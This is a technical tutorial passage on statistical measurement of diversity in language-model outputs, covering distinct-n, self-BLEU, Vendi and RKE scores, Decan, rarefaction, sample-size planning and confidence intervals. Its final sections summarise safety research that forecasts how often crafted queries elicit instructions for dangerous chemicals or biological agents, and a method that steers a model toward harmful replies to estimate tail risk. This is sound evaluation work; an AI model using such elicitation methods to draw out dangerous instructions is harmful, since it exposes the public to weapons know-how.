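An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so n here is not the sample size. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. If ten outputs contain 800 words, of which 320 are different, distinct-1 is 0.40.

The number of distinct words divided by the total number of words falls as text accumulates, because fewer of the added words are new, just as the number of categories per draw falls in larger samples. A model that writes long outputs therefore scores lower than one that writes short outputs with the same vocabulary, and either model scores lower with 100 outputs than with ten.

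Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by fixing the amount of text. They collected one output for each of 10,000 prompts per task, then computed distinct-n from 40,000 n-grams drawn at random. This amounts to rarefaction with a single random draw, and Hurlbert's exact formula would give the average over all possible draws. HD-D, an older measure of vocabulary, already uses such an average. It is the expected number of different words in a random subsample, usually of 42 words, divided by the size of the subsample. A subsample that small mostly reflects how evenly a writer uses common words, so HD-D carries little information about rare ones.

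### Expectation-adjusted distinct

Another approach divides the number of different words by the number that a sample of that length should contain. The expected number comes from the formula for distinct categories. If a vocabulary has V words and all are equally likely, every pᵢ is 1/V, and a text of C words contains on average

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)

different words. Expectation-adjusted distinct is the observed number divided by this one.

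The adjustment assumes that all words are equally likely, and it removes the effect of sample size when that is true. If we treat Wide's answers as words and set V to 50, the score averages exactly 1 at every sample size. Tailed's answers are not equally likely, so its average score changes with sample size even when V is set to its true richness of 101. The average is 0.62 after 10 draws, 0.59 after 50 and 0.93 after 500.

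Real words are much less evenly distributed than Tailed's answers. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, note that the number of different words in a body of text grows as a power of the total, with an exponent below 1. Suppose it is 15 times the square root of the total, and V is 30,000:

| Words in sample | Different words | Distinct-1 | Expected if equally likely | Adjusted score |
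|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 474 | 0.47 | 984 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 8,504 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 4,743 | 0.05 | 28,930 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 0.02 | 30,000 | 0.50 |

In short texts, equally likely words would hardly ever repeat, so the expected number is close to C and the adjusted score is almost the same as ordinary distinct-1. In very long texts, the expected number is close to V, so the score is roughly the number of different words divided by a constant and rises as the text gets longer.

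*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) derives the second of these limits. It also reports that on several sets of conversations and social media posts, the original score fell roughly linearly with length while the adjusted score stayed consistent. That can happen in the middle range of lengths, as in the table between 10,000 and 100,000 words. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the adjusted score "length-independent", but this is true only if all words in the vocabulary are equally likely.

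With longer n-grams, the adjustment can have almost no effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes the score from ten outputs per prompt and sets V to the vocabulary size raised to the power n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible pairs. Ten 200-token outputs contain about 2,000 pairs in total, and the expected number of different pairs is 0.0002 less than that. The adjusted score therefore matches ordinary distinct-2 to six decimal places and falls in the same way as outputs get longer.

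### Self-BLEU and compression ratios

BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also appear in one or more reference texts. *Self-BLEU* applies it to a model's own outputs, so higher values mean less diversity. The name refers to two different calculations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* scores each output using all the others as references, whereas Shaib and colleagues describe an average over pairs of texts.

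The number of outputs strongly affects the first version, because a word sequence counts as a match if it appears in any of the references. Suppose each output is a single word drawn from Wide's 50 equally likely answers. The share of outputs that match at least one other is 17% on average in a sample of ten, 63% in a sample of 50 and 86% in a sample of 100. An evaluator who collected more outputs would conclude that the model was more repetitive. In this simple case, the score is one minus the share of singletons, which is the Good–Turing estimate of sample coverage. It measures how complete the sample is, and even a very diverse model can produce a complete sample. The pairwise version averages 2% at every sample size.

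A *compression ratio* is the size of all the outputs joined into one file, divided by the file's size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repeated phrases compress well, so a higher ratio means less diversity. More text usually raises the ratio, because each new passage can repeat something earlier. However, gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,500 words. If the outputs are 100-word summaries, gzip compares each one with only about the 55 before it. Adding outputs beyond that point has little effect on the ratio, but the order and length of the outputs still affect it.

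Shaib and colleagues compared six models' summaries of 500 news articles and found that most diversity scores were closely related to length. Across the sources they compared, the correlation with total words was 0.87 for the compression ratio and 0.81 for the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4. It was only 0.24 for self-BLEU, but the self-BLEU scores were all below 0.05, so they varied little. Every source also had the same number of texts, so the low correlation does not show that self-BLEU scores can be compared safely across samples of different sizes.

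Correlations like these mix bias with real differences, since models that write longer texts may also repeat themselves more. The correlation for HD-D was 0.86, even though its fixed subsample size removes the direct effect of sample size. Cutting all texts to the same length gives clearer evidence. On a second set of articles, StableLM's summaries averaged 109 words and had the highest compression ratio of the six models, 2.75, while FlanT5's averaged 21 words and had a ratio of 2.67. After Shaib and colleagues cut every text to the length of the shortest, FlanT5 had the highest ratio, at 2.49, and StableLM's fell to 2.34. The original news articles also looked more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries at full length, with ratios of 2.51 and 2.39, but less repetitive at equal length, with ratios of 2.16 and 2.21.

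Cutting texts short limits the comparison to their openings. Models often open with stock phrases, so a model that starts every answer the same way but then varies widely will look more repetitive than it is.

### Mean pairwise similarity

Many evaluators average the similarity of every pair of outputs. They can measure similarity using shared words or embeddings, which are commonly compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If the outputs are drawn independently, every pair of different outputs has the same expected similarity, so the average over those pairs is an unbiased estimate of it regardless of the number of outputs.

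The bias appears when the average also includes each output's similarity to itself, which is always 1. A full table of n outputs has n² entries, and n of them are self-pairs, so

average with self-pairs = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × average without self-pairs

This is the same formula as for the plug-in Simpson index. If the true average similarity is 0.60, the estimate averages 0.64 with ten outputs and 0.604 with 100. Averaging the whole similarity table in code produces this error. Guo and colleagues avoid it by averaging only over pairs of different outputs.

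The error is less harmful here than for Hill numbers. With n outputs per model, it multiplies each model's average dissimilarity (one minus similarity) by 1 − 1/n, so the ratio between two models' dissimilarities stays correct if both samples are the same size. Multiplying a published figure by n/(n − 1) corrects it exactly.

An unbiased average can still be imprecise. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, but each output belongs to nine of them, so one unusual output affects nine similarities. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the true average for Tailed is 0.25. Estimates from ten outputs have a standard deviation of 0.16, but it would be 0.06 if the 45 pairs were independent.

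Although the average is unbiased with respect to the number of outputs, it can still change with their length, because longer texts tend to have more words in common. Shaib and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between total length and average similarity based on the longest shared sequence of words.

### The Vendi score

Average similarity can hide differences in how outputs vary. Suppose a model writes two sets of four story outlines, and each pair of outlines within a set scores 0.5 for sharing a setting plus 0.5 for sharing a tone. The first set contains two funny stories at sea and two sad stories in a city. The second contains one story for each combination of those settings and tones. The average similarity across the six pairs is 1/3 in both sets, although the second set has twice as many kinds of story.

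The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2023) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, distinguishes these sets. To compute it, an evaluator arranges the similarities of n outputs in an n × n matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. For any valid similarity function, the eigenvalues λᵢ of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of category frequencies in the formula for a Hill number:

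Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The first set of stories has a Vendi score of 2, and the second has 2.8. The order-2 version, also called the *RKE score*, is 1/Σλᵢ², which gives 2 for the first set and 2.7 for the second.

If similarity is 1 for outputs in the same category and 0 otherwise, these scores equal the plug-in Hill numbers. A category with xᵢ outputs forms a block of ones in the matrix and contributes a single non-zero eigenvalue, xᵢ/n, the category's observed frequency.

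Neither score can therefore exceed n, the number of outputs sampled. With ten draws from Wide, the order-2 score is about 8.5 when the true value is 50, and getting within 10% of the true value takes about 440 draws. Small samples of very different outputs have the same problem under any similarity function, because a matrix for ten outputs has only ten eigenvalues.

The bias of the RKE score is simple to correct. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared similarity over all n² pairs, including pairs of an output with itself. Leaving out these self-pairs makes the average unbiased, and its reciprocal is then nearly unbiased if the sample is not too small. For outputs sorted into categories, this is the usual estimate based on matching pairs. The ordinary Vendi score, which, like entropy, involves logarithms, has no similarly simple correction.

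In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues criticize both average similarity and the Vendi score, arguing that adding an output should never reduce diversity and that adding an exact duplicate should not change it. Their alternative, *magnitude*, is the sum of the entries in the inverse of the similarity matrix. For two outputs with similarity s, it is 2/(1 + s), which rises from 1 for identical outputs to 2 for completely different ones. They calculate magnitude over a range of distance scales, from one at which all the outputs count as one to one at which nearly all count separately.

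These requirements make sense for describing a fixed collection of texts but are less suitable for estimating a model's diversity, because duplicates show how often the model repeats itself. A measure that can only rise as outputs are added behaves like a count of categories. At the finest scale, magnitude approaches the number of distinct outputs in the sample, so comparing the magnitudes of 100 outputs and 1,000 outputs would mostly reflect the difference in sample size.

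### How many outputs the Vendi score needs

With some similarity functions, the Vendi score keeps rising long after the RKE score has settled. Suppose every pair of different outputs has a similarity of 0.8:

| Outputs | Average similarity | Vendi score | RKE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 1.56 |

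One large eigenvalue represents what the outputs have in common and stays near 0.8. As more outputs are added, the remaining 0.2 is split among more and smaller eigenvalues. Entropy gives these small eigenvalues considerable weight, while squaring makes them negligible.

Whether the score can keep rising as outputs are added depends on the similarity function. With cosine similarity, the number of non-zero eigenvalues cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, so the score has an upper limit even with unlimited outputs. A Gaussian kernel, under which similarity decreases with the squared distance between embeddings, has no such limit.

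In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested both functions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With cosine similarity and 768-dimensional embeddings, the Vendi score had almost converged by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still growing considerably at 20,000. They couldn't find out where the growth would stop because computing time grows with the cube of the sample size. They saw the same contrast in paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries. The RKE score nearly converged within 10,000 images under both functions.

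They also prove that the RKE score converges for every similarity function that gives identical outputs a similarity of 1. With 95% confidence, the sample and true values of 1/√RKE differ by at most about √(118/n), where n is the number of outputs in the sample. This bound is too loose to be useful for small samples. Because both values lie between 0 and 1, it rules out nothing until the sample has more than 118 outputs. Even with 20,000 outputs and a true score of 50, the bound allows estimates from 21 to 240.

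Studies of language models typically use much smaller samples for each prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* draws ten outputs. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) also draw ten in *I've Seen How This Goes*, and mention an earlier study that used 16. These samples are hundreds of times smaller than those in which Ospanov and Farnia saw convergence. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ImageNet covers a thousand kinds of object and answers to one prompt usually vary much less. If the true score for a prompt is about 2, ten outputs may be enough for a rough estimate of the order-2 score. But an evaluator can't tell this from the score alone, since ten outputs cannot give a score above 10 for any model. Plotting the score for subsamples of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 outputs would show whether it was still rising.

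For similarity functions with no upper limit, Ospanov and Farnia propose a *truncated Vendi score*. It keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the rest equally among them, so that they still add up to 1. The sample size it needs grows in proportion to t. In their tests with t set to 10,000, the score converged shortly after 10,000 samples. Two popular shortcuts for computing the Vendi score in fact estimate this truncated score.

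Truncation replaces the target with one that is easier to estimate. With same-or-different similarity and t set to 20, Wide and a model with 500 equally likely answers both have a true score of 20. A sample of ten outputs is unaffected, because it has only ten eigenvalues. Truncation is useful for comparing large samples if the evaluator uses the same t throughout and reports it.

### Comparing models with their training data

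*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) shows how much sample size can affect these scores. Wu and Farnia took short passages from the training data of three open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. In the main experiment, each model generated the next two tokens from the first three tokens of a passage, and Wu and Farnia compared these continuations with the original ones.

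Each passage has only one original continuation, so they could not measure diversity separately for each opening. They instead used a conditional version of the Vendi score. This takes the entropy of the similarity matrix for pairs of openings and continuations, subtracts the entropy of the matrix for openings alone, and converts the difference to an effective number. The table shows their results for OLMo at two sample sizes, with the model sampling from its unfiltered distribution.

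| Score | Text | 10,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Vendi | Training data | 221 | 339 |
| Conditional Vendi | OLMo | 199 | 297 |
| Conditional RKE | Training data | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| Conditional RKE | OLMo | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Distinct-2 | Training data | 0.769 | 0.709 |
| Distinct-2 | OLMo | 0.627 | 0.558 |

Doubling the sample raised the conditional Vendi score of the training data by 53%, left the order-2 score unchanged and lowered distinct-2 by 8%. Comparing OLMo's score of 297 from 20,000 pairs with the training data's 221 from 10,000 would make the model look more diverse than its training data.

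At equal sample sizes, the model was less diverse on all three scores, but the gap in the Vendi score grew from 23 to 41 when the sample doubled. A larger model, OLMo-3-7B, had a Vendi score 6% below that of the training data at 2,500 pairs and 12% below at 20,000. The training data's score was still rising, by 8% between 17,500 and 20,000 pairs, so neither the scores nor the gap had levelled off.

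Wu and Farnia prove that the conditional score is too low on average in any finite sample and never falls, on average, as the sample grows. They also derive the approximate bias in conditional entropy for data sorted into categories:

shortfall ≈ (number of possible opening–continuation pairs − number of possible openings) / (2n)

This resembles the Miller–Madow correction. Since the openings are the same in both groups, the group with more possible continuations has the larger shortfall. In large samples, the measured gap is therefore smaller than the true one, which supports the conclusion that the models are less diverse than their training data. The order-2 score also supports this conclusion, since it is about 16% lower for OLMo at both sample sizes. The evidence for any particular size of gap is much weaker at order 1.

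The scores also depend heavily on the similarity function. With 20,000 pairs, OLMo's training data had a conditional Vendi score of 339 with a Gaussian kernel, 8.7 with a polynomial kernel and 2.7 with cosine similarity. Calling any of these "the effective number of continuations" without naming the function would be misleading. Choosing a function is similar to deciding how finely to sort outputs into categories, and functions that separate outputs more finely generally need larger samples.

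Wu and Farnia also counted names of countries, sports and occupations in the continuations, which gives results that are easier to interpret. The 20,000 original continuations mentioned 95 countries, and OLMo's mentioned 83. The effective numbers of countries at order 1 were 54 and 42, respectively. These are plug-in values, and one group may have mentioned countries more often than the other. Rarefying both groups to the same number of mentions would remove that difference in sampling effort.

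### Decan and the surprise of the next output

Khoriaty and colleagues measure diversity by how well a language model can predict one output after reading others. Their score, Decan, uses a base model, meaning one without training to follow instructions:

1. Put the outputs in random order after the prompt and have the base model read them.
2. Record how surprising each output is, given the ones before it, in bits per byte of text. Call the surprise of the k-th output aₖ.
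3. Repeat with many random orders and average, which gives a curve from a₁ to aₙ.
4. Multiply the last value, aₙ, by a coherence factor that is low when the base model finds the individual outputs implausible.

If the outputs repeat one another, the base model learns the pattern and aₙ is low. Random characters are always surprising, but the coherence factor keeps them from scoring as highly diverse.

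Decan falls as the number of outputs grows, whereas the Vendi score rises. In one test with ten outputs per set, the first output was about equally surprising in sets of varied texts (0.78 bits per byte) and repetitive texts (0.80). By the tenth output, the values had fallen to 0.31 and 0.16, respectively. Khoriaty and colleagues explain that surprise does not settle at a meaningful final value, because even a diverse model becomes predictable with enough examples. They conclude that the number of outputs must be the same for all the models in a comparison. Their own experiments used 5, 10 or 20 outputs, so their scores are comparable only within each experiment.

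Even with equal sample sizes, Decan would barely separate some models whose diversity differs tenfold. If a model has 100 equally likely kinds of output, the twentieth output repeats an earlier kind 17% of the time. With 1,000 kinds, it does so 2% of the time. The twentieth output is usually a new kind in both cases, so it would be almost equally surprising. Decan worked well over a smaller range. When Khoriaty and colleagues built sets of 20 short texts about rain in one to ten formats, such as haiku and recipes, the surprise of the last text rose steadily with the number of formats, from 9 bits to 78.

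Length also affects Decan, because text becomes more predictable as an output goes on. To compare four training stages of OLMo-2-7B, Khoriaty and colleagues drew ten outputs per prompt and cut each prompt's outputs to the same length. They dropped the 111 of 300 prompts where this length was below 50 bytes. On the larger of their two sets of prompts, the score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after training on example answers and 0.28 at the end of training. The curve for each later stage was below the base model's from the second output onward, so the choice of n, up to ten, did not affect which was more diverse.

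The score has other weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. In another test, sets that mixed coherent and incoherent texts scored higher than varied sets in which every text was coherent. On sets of five human-written responses, Decan separated varied sets from repetitive ones with at most 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for a score based on embeddings.

### Rarefying these scores

A random subset of independent outputs has the same distribution as an independent sample of the same size. An evaluator can therefore rarefy any of these scores by computing it on many random subsets of m outputs and averaging the results. For some scores, an exact formula or a simple correction makes the repeated subsampling unnecessary.

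| Score | Effect of more outputs | How to compare unequal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Falls | Use the exact rarefaction formula on the n-gram counts |
| Expectation-adjusted distinct | Falls, then rises | Replace it with rarefied distinct-n |
| Self-BLEU, all others as references | Rises | Average over random subsets |
| Compression ratio | Usually rises | Average over random subsets in random order, cut to equal length |
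| Average similarity without self-pairs | No change on average | Compare directly |
| RKE | Rises, then levels off | Leave out self-pairs, or use the order-2 formula for Hill numbers |
| Vendi, magnitude | Rises | Average over random subsets |
| Decan | Falls | Read each curve at the same k and recompute the score |

For distinct-n, the evaluator can rarefy to the same number of n-grams or the same number of outputs. Using the same number of n-grams compares vocabularies regardless of output length. Using the same number of outputs estimates how much variety a reader will find in, for example, ten answers, whether they are long or short. When rarefying by outputs, xᵢ in the formula is the number of outputs that contain n-gram i, and the result is the expected number of different n-grams in m outputs.

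The earlier formula for the order-2 Hill number at any sample size still applies to the RKE score, with S now the average squared similarity over pairs of different outputs. Decan needs no separate formula because it already averages over random orderings. Its average value at k = 10 from a sample of 20 estimates the value for a sample of 10.

Standardizing to equal coverage is harder because sample coverage is defined for categories. A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't establish whether two outputs belong to the same category, so there are no singletons to count. An evaluator who suspects that one model's sample is less complete than another's has to choose a similarity threshold, sort the outputs into categories and estimate coverage from the counts.

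## Choosing sample sizes and reporting uncertainty

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test many prompts or draw many outputs for each one. Testing many prompts does not make up for drawing few outputs per prompt, though evaluators often assume it does.

### Averaging over prompts does not remove bias

Suppose each of 1,000 prompts behaves like Wide, with 50 equally likely answers, and the evaluator draws ten outputs per prompt. The average number of categories observed per prompt will be about 9.15, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, even though the true number is 50. Testing 100,000 prompts would narrow the interval to ±0.005, but it would still be centred on 9.15.

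For an average over P randomly chosen prompts, the expected squared error is

bias² + (variance between prompts + variance within prompts) / P

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. The bias depends on the number of draws per prompt, so only more draws per prompt or a better estimator can reduce it.

Ten draws are too few for Chao1, the usual correction, to help much. Its estimate averages about 38 answers on these prompts and cannot exceed 50.5 with ten draws, even when thousands of answers are possible.

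An evaluator could still detect the undersampling from the 10,000 outputs. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is nearly unbiased, so averaging it over prompts works well. Here the average estimated coverage would be 17%, close to the true 18%. Reporting this next to the 9.15 would show readers that most of each prompt's answers were still unseen.

### When a few draws per prompt are enough

Spreading the sampling budget over many prompts is right when the estimate for each prompt is unbiased. This holds for estimates of the chance that two outputs agree, the average similarity between different outputs, and the rate of a single behaviour such as refusal. Two outputs per prompt are enough to estimate average agreement, and one is enough to estimate an average refusal rate.

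The table compares four ways to allocate 10,000 outputs. Half of all possible prompts always get the same answer and the other half behave like Wide, so the true average richness is 25.5 and the true average agreement is 0.51. The margins are for 95% confidence intervals.

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Average categories seen | Margin | Margin for average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
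| 1,000 | 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 22.2 | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 200 | 25.1 | 6.7 | 0.14 |

The design with the most prompts is the best for measuring agreement but the worst for measuring richness, where its tiny margin of error makes the result look very reliable.

To report agreement as a Hill number, the evaluator should average the match rates across prompts and then take the reciprocal, because taking the reciprocal for each prompt separately would give an infinite value for any prompt with no matching outputs. However, the least diverse prompts dominate the result. For example, two prompts with effective numbers of 1 and 100 have an average match rate of 0.505, which converts to an effective number of 1.98.

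Single draws also work for studying a model's replies over the whole mixture of prompts, such as the kinds of harmful reply it gives across all requests.

An evaluator who wants an order-2 estimate for each prompt needs more draws. Tiffeau-Mayer shows that estimates become very noisy when a sample is smaller than about √(2S), where S is the number of categories. A sample of that size from S equally likely categories contains about one matching pair on average. For Wide, the threshold is ten outputs, and with 100 outputs the standard error of the estimated match rate is 10% of the true value. For Tailed, the standard error with 100 outputs is 20%, because the estimate depends heavily on how often the common answer happens to appear in the sample.

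### Planning with a pilot

The evaluator rarely knows in advance how many draws a prompt needs, but a small pilot sample can give a rough answer. The formula for extrapolating coverage, given earlier, can be rearranged to find the number of extra outputs. If d is the largest acceptable probability of unseen categories, then

extra outputs ≈ ln(dn/f1) / ln(B) − 1, where B = (n − 1)f1 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2)

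The 20 answers from earlier sections can serve as the pilot. They include four singletons and two doubletons, so B is 76/80, or 0.95, and the estimated coverage is 0.81.

| Target coverage | Extra outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 13 | 33 |
| 0.95 | 27 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 58 | 78 |

According to Chao and colleagues, the coverage formula is reliable only when there are fewer extra outputs than outputs in the original sample. The evaluator can therefore use the pilot to plan for coverage of 0.90, but not 0.95 or 0.99. For a higher target, the evaluator should collect at most 20 more outputs, estimate coverage again from all the outputs, and make a new plan.

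Even the figure of 13 is uncertain. With one doubleton instead of two, the formula would give 26, and with three it would give 9. Averaging the singleton and doubleton counts over a group of similar prompts gives a steadier plan than treating each prompt separately.

Long extrapolations tend to overestimate coverage when rare categories differ in probability. For the model with 50 answers of probability 0.01 and 500 of probability 0.001, applying the formula to the expected counts in 100 draws gives a predicted coverage of 90% after 609 draws. The true coverage at that point is only 73%, and reaching 90% takes about 1,600 draws.

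A complete plan has two stages:

1. Draw the same number of outputs, such as 20, for every model and prompt. Sort them and estimate coverage.
2. Choose a target coverage that the budget allows for the least complete model. Spend the remaining outputs on the models and prompts below the target, without more than doubling any sample before estimating again.

If every output comes from the same sampling frame, the evaluator can keep the pilot outputs in the final sample. The evaluator should not average an incomplete prompt with complete ones as if they were equivalent. If some prompts can't reach the target, the evaluator should compare at a lower coverage that every prompt reaches, or leave those prompts out for every model and say so.

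### Stopping when coverage looks high enough

An evaluator who checks estimated coverage after every output and stops as soon as it reaches the target tends to stop when the estimate is too high by chance. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and otherwise gives an answer it practically never repeats. Its true coverage stays near 90% however many outputs the evaluator draws, so it won't reach a target of 95%.

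An evaluator who starts checking at 20 outputs still has a 39% chance of stopping at the first check because the estimate is at least 95%. Checking again after every new output raises the chance of stopping at some point to about 45%. With a minimum of 100 outputs, the chance of stopping at the first check falls to 6%.

A better procedure is to calculate the size of the next batch and draw all of it before checking again. Setting a high minimum sample size also helps. To remove the remaining bias, the evaluator can draw a fresh batch after stopping and calculate the share of its outputs that belong to categories missing from the earlier sample. This share is an unbiased estimate of the total probability of all the categories the earlier sample missed. In this example, about ten of 100 fresh outputs would belong to missing categories, giving an estimated coverage of about 90%.

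### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A confidence interval should show how much a result would vary if the evaluator repeated the study. The *bootstrap* estimates this variation by repeatedly drawing new random samples from the data, recomputing the measure for each one, and taking the spread of the results.

The plain bootstrap draws n outputs with replacement from the n observed outputs. It works badly for diversity because a resample can lose observed categories but can't add new ones. Each category that appears only once in the 20 answers has a 36% chance of being absent from a resample. Resamples contain 6.3 of the eight observed categories on average, although 20 new outputs from the model could easily contain nine or ten.

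Chao and colleagues instead draw from an invented population that includes unseen categories:

1. Estimate the number of unseen categories with Chao1 and round it up. For the 20 answers, 3.8 becomes 4, for a total of 12 categories.
2. Give the unseen categories equal shares of the missing probability. Here that is 0.19/4, or about 0.048 each.
3. Reduce the probabilities of the observed categories so that everything adds up to one. The reduction is proportionally largest for the rarest, because observed categories' frequencies are too high on average. Each singleton falls from 0.05 to 0.015, while the most common answer stays at almost exactly 0.40.
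4. Draw a new sample from this population and recompute the measure. Repeat 200 times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the 200 results as the standard error, and report the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

This gives 8 ± 2.5 categories in 20 outputs. The interval describes how many categories another 20 outputs would contain, not the richness, which Chao1 estimates to be at least 11.8.

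The example also shows a weakness of the method in small samples. The invented categories are three times as probable as the observed singletons, although unseen categories should be rarer. Chao and colleagues say that treating the unseen categories as equally likely has little effect on the standard error, but Tiffeau-Mayer found serious errors at order 2. In simulations with 1,000 species, the Chao bootstrap had the largest bias of the methods tested and usually overestimated the uncertainty.

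Tiffeau-Mayer's own formula needs no resampling. Let S be the share of matching pairs and T the share of matching triples, Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1)(xᵢ − 2) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)). The estimated variance of S is

(aT − bS² + cS) / (1 − b)

where a = 4(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)), b = 2(2n − 3)/(n(n − 1)) and c = 2/(n(n − 1)). On plant counts from 20 sites in Dutch dunes, the error bars from this formula did not overlap for 44% of pairs of sites, compared with 29% for the Chao bootstrap. An evaluator using the bootstrap on small samples could therefore miss real differences.

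For the 20 answers, S is 0.189 with a standard error of 0.070. An approximate 95% interval for S runs from 0.052 to 0.327, which corresponds to an effective number between 3 and 19. That is a sixfold range, even though order 2 is the easiest order to estimate.

Evaluators who rarefy by drawing many random subsamples can understate the uncertainty if they report the spread between subsamples. That spread shrinks to zero as the subsample approaches the full sample, because there is only one way to choose all the outputs. Chao and colleagues recommend the wider, "unconditional" variance for most purposes, since it reflects how much a new sample from the same source would differ.

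### Resampling prompts as well as outputs

If a claim is meant to apply to prompts outside the test, the interval must also reflect the choice of prompts. The last row of the earlier table uses 50 prompts with 200 draws each. Resampling only the outputs would give average agreement a margin of about 0.0002. The correct margin is 0.14, because another random set of 50 prompts could easily include more or fewer prompts that always get the same answer.

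The evaluator should choose prompts at random with replacement, then resample the outputs within each chosen prompt. But when the result is a simple average of one score per prompt, it is enough to resample the prompts and keep each one's outputs unchanged. The scores already vary because each is based on a limited number of outputs, so resampling the outputs too would count some of that noise twice.

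When two models answer the same prompts, each resample should use the same set of prompts for both. Otherwise, variation between easy and hard prompts will add noise to the measured difference between the models. Resampling only the outputs is correct if the claim is only about the prompts tested.

None of these intervals removes bias. In the opening example, resampling both prompts and outputs would still produce a narrow interval around a number far below 50. The intervals also don't account for sorting errors.

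### Behaviour that never appears

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Zero cases in 1,000 outputs rule out rates above about 0.3%. A rate just below that would still produce almost 3,000 cases in a million outputs. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 outputs with no cases.

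The bound requires independent draws from the whole mixture of prompts. Suppose 2% of prompts always trigger a harmful reply and the rest never do. A test with 100 random prompts and ten draws from each has a 13% chance of including none of the prompts that trigger harmful replies. The evaluator would then have 1,000 harmless outputs, but a bound of 0.3% would be wrong because the true rate is 2%. The safe bound uses the number of prompts, which gives 3%.

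The probability of one specific harm differs from the total probability of all unseen categories. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are singletons, the chance that the next output belongs to a new category is about 20%. But if an evaluator chose one harm in advance and never saw it in those outputs, the upper bound on its probability is 0.3%. If all 1,000 outputs are identical refusals, there are no singletons, so the estimated probability of unseen categories is zero, but the upper bound for a harmful reply is still 0.3%.

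### Forecasting rare failures

Small tests can miss failures that appear once millions of people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict such failures by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a failure. Sampling one output per query can estimate the average of this probability but not how it varies between queries. If 1,000 queries are sampled once each and ten outputs are failures, every query might fail 1% of the time, or ten queries might always fail and the rest never.

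Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test, convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

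A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. For example, suppose that on the line the worst query in 100 has a failure rate of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast failure rate for the worst query in 100,000 is then about 1.7%.

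In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base versions on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

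Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

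In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary evaluation, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. They counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit a harmful response more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%.

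The results are good evidence that the most dangerous queries follow a regular pattern, at least for prompts from one source, but weaker evidence about real deployments. The forecasts depend on only ten queries, and the largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where test queries differ from real ones or where attackers adapt to the model's replies.

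*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a cheaper way to measure a rare failure on a given query. The method first alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. It then samples from the unsafe version and weights each output by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

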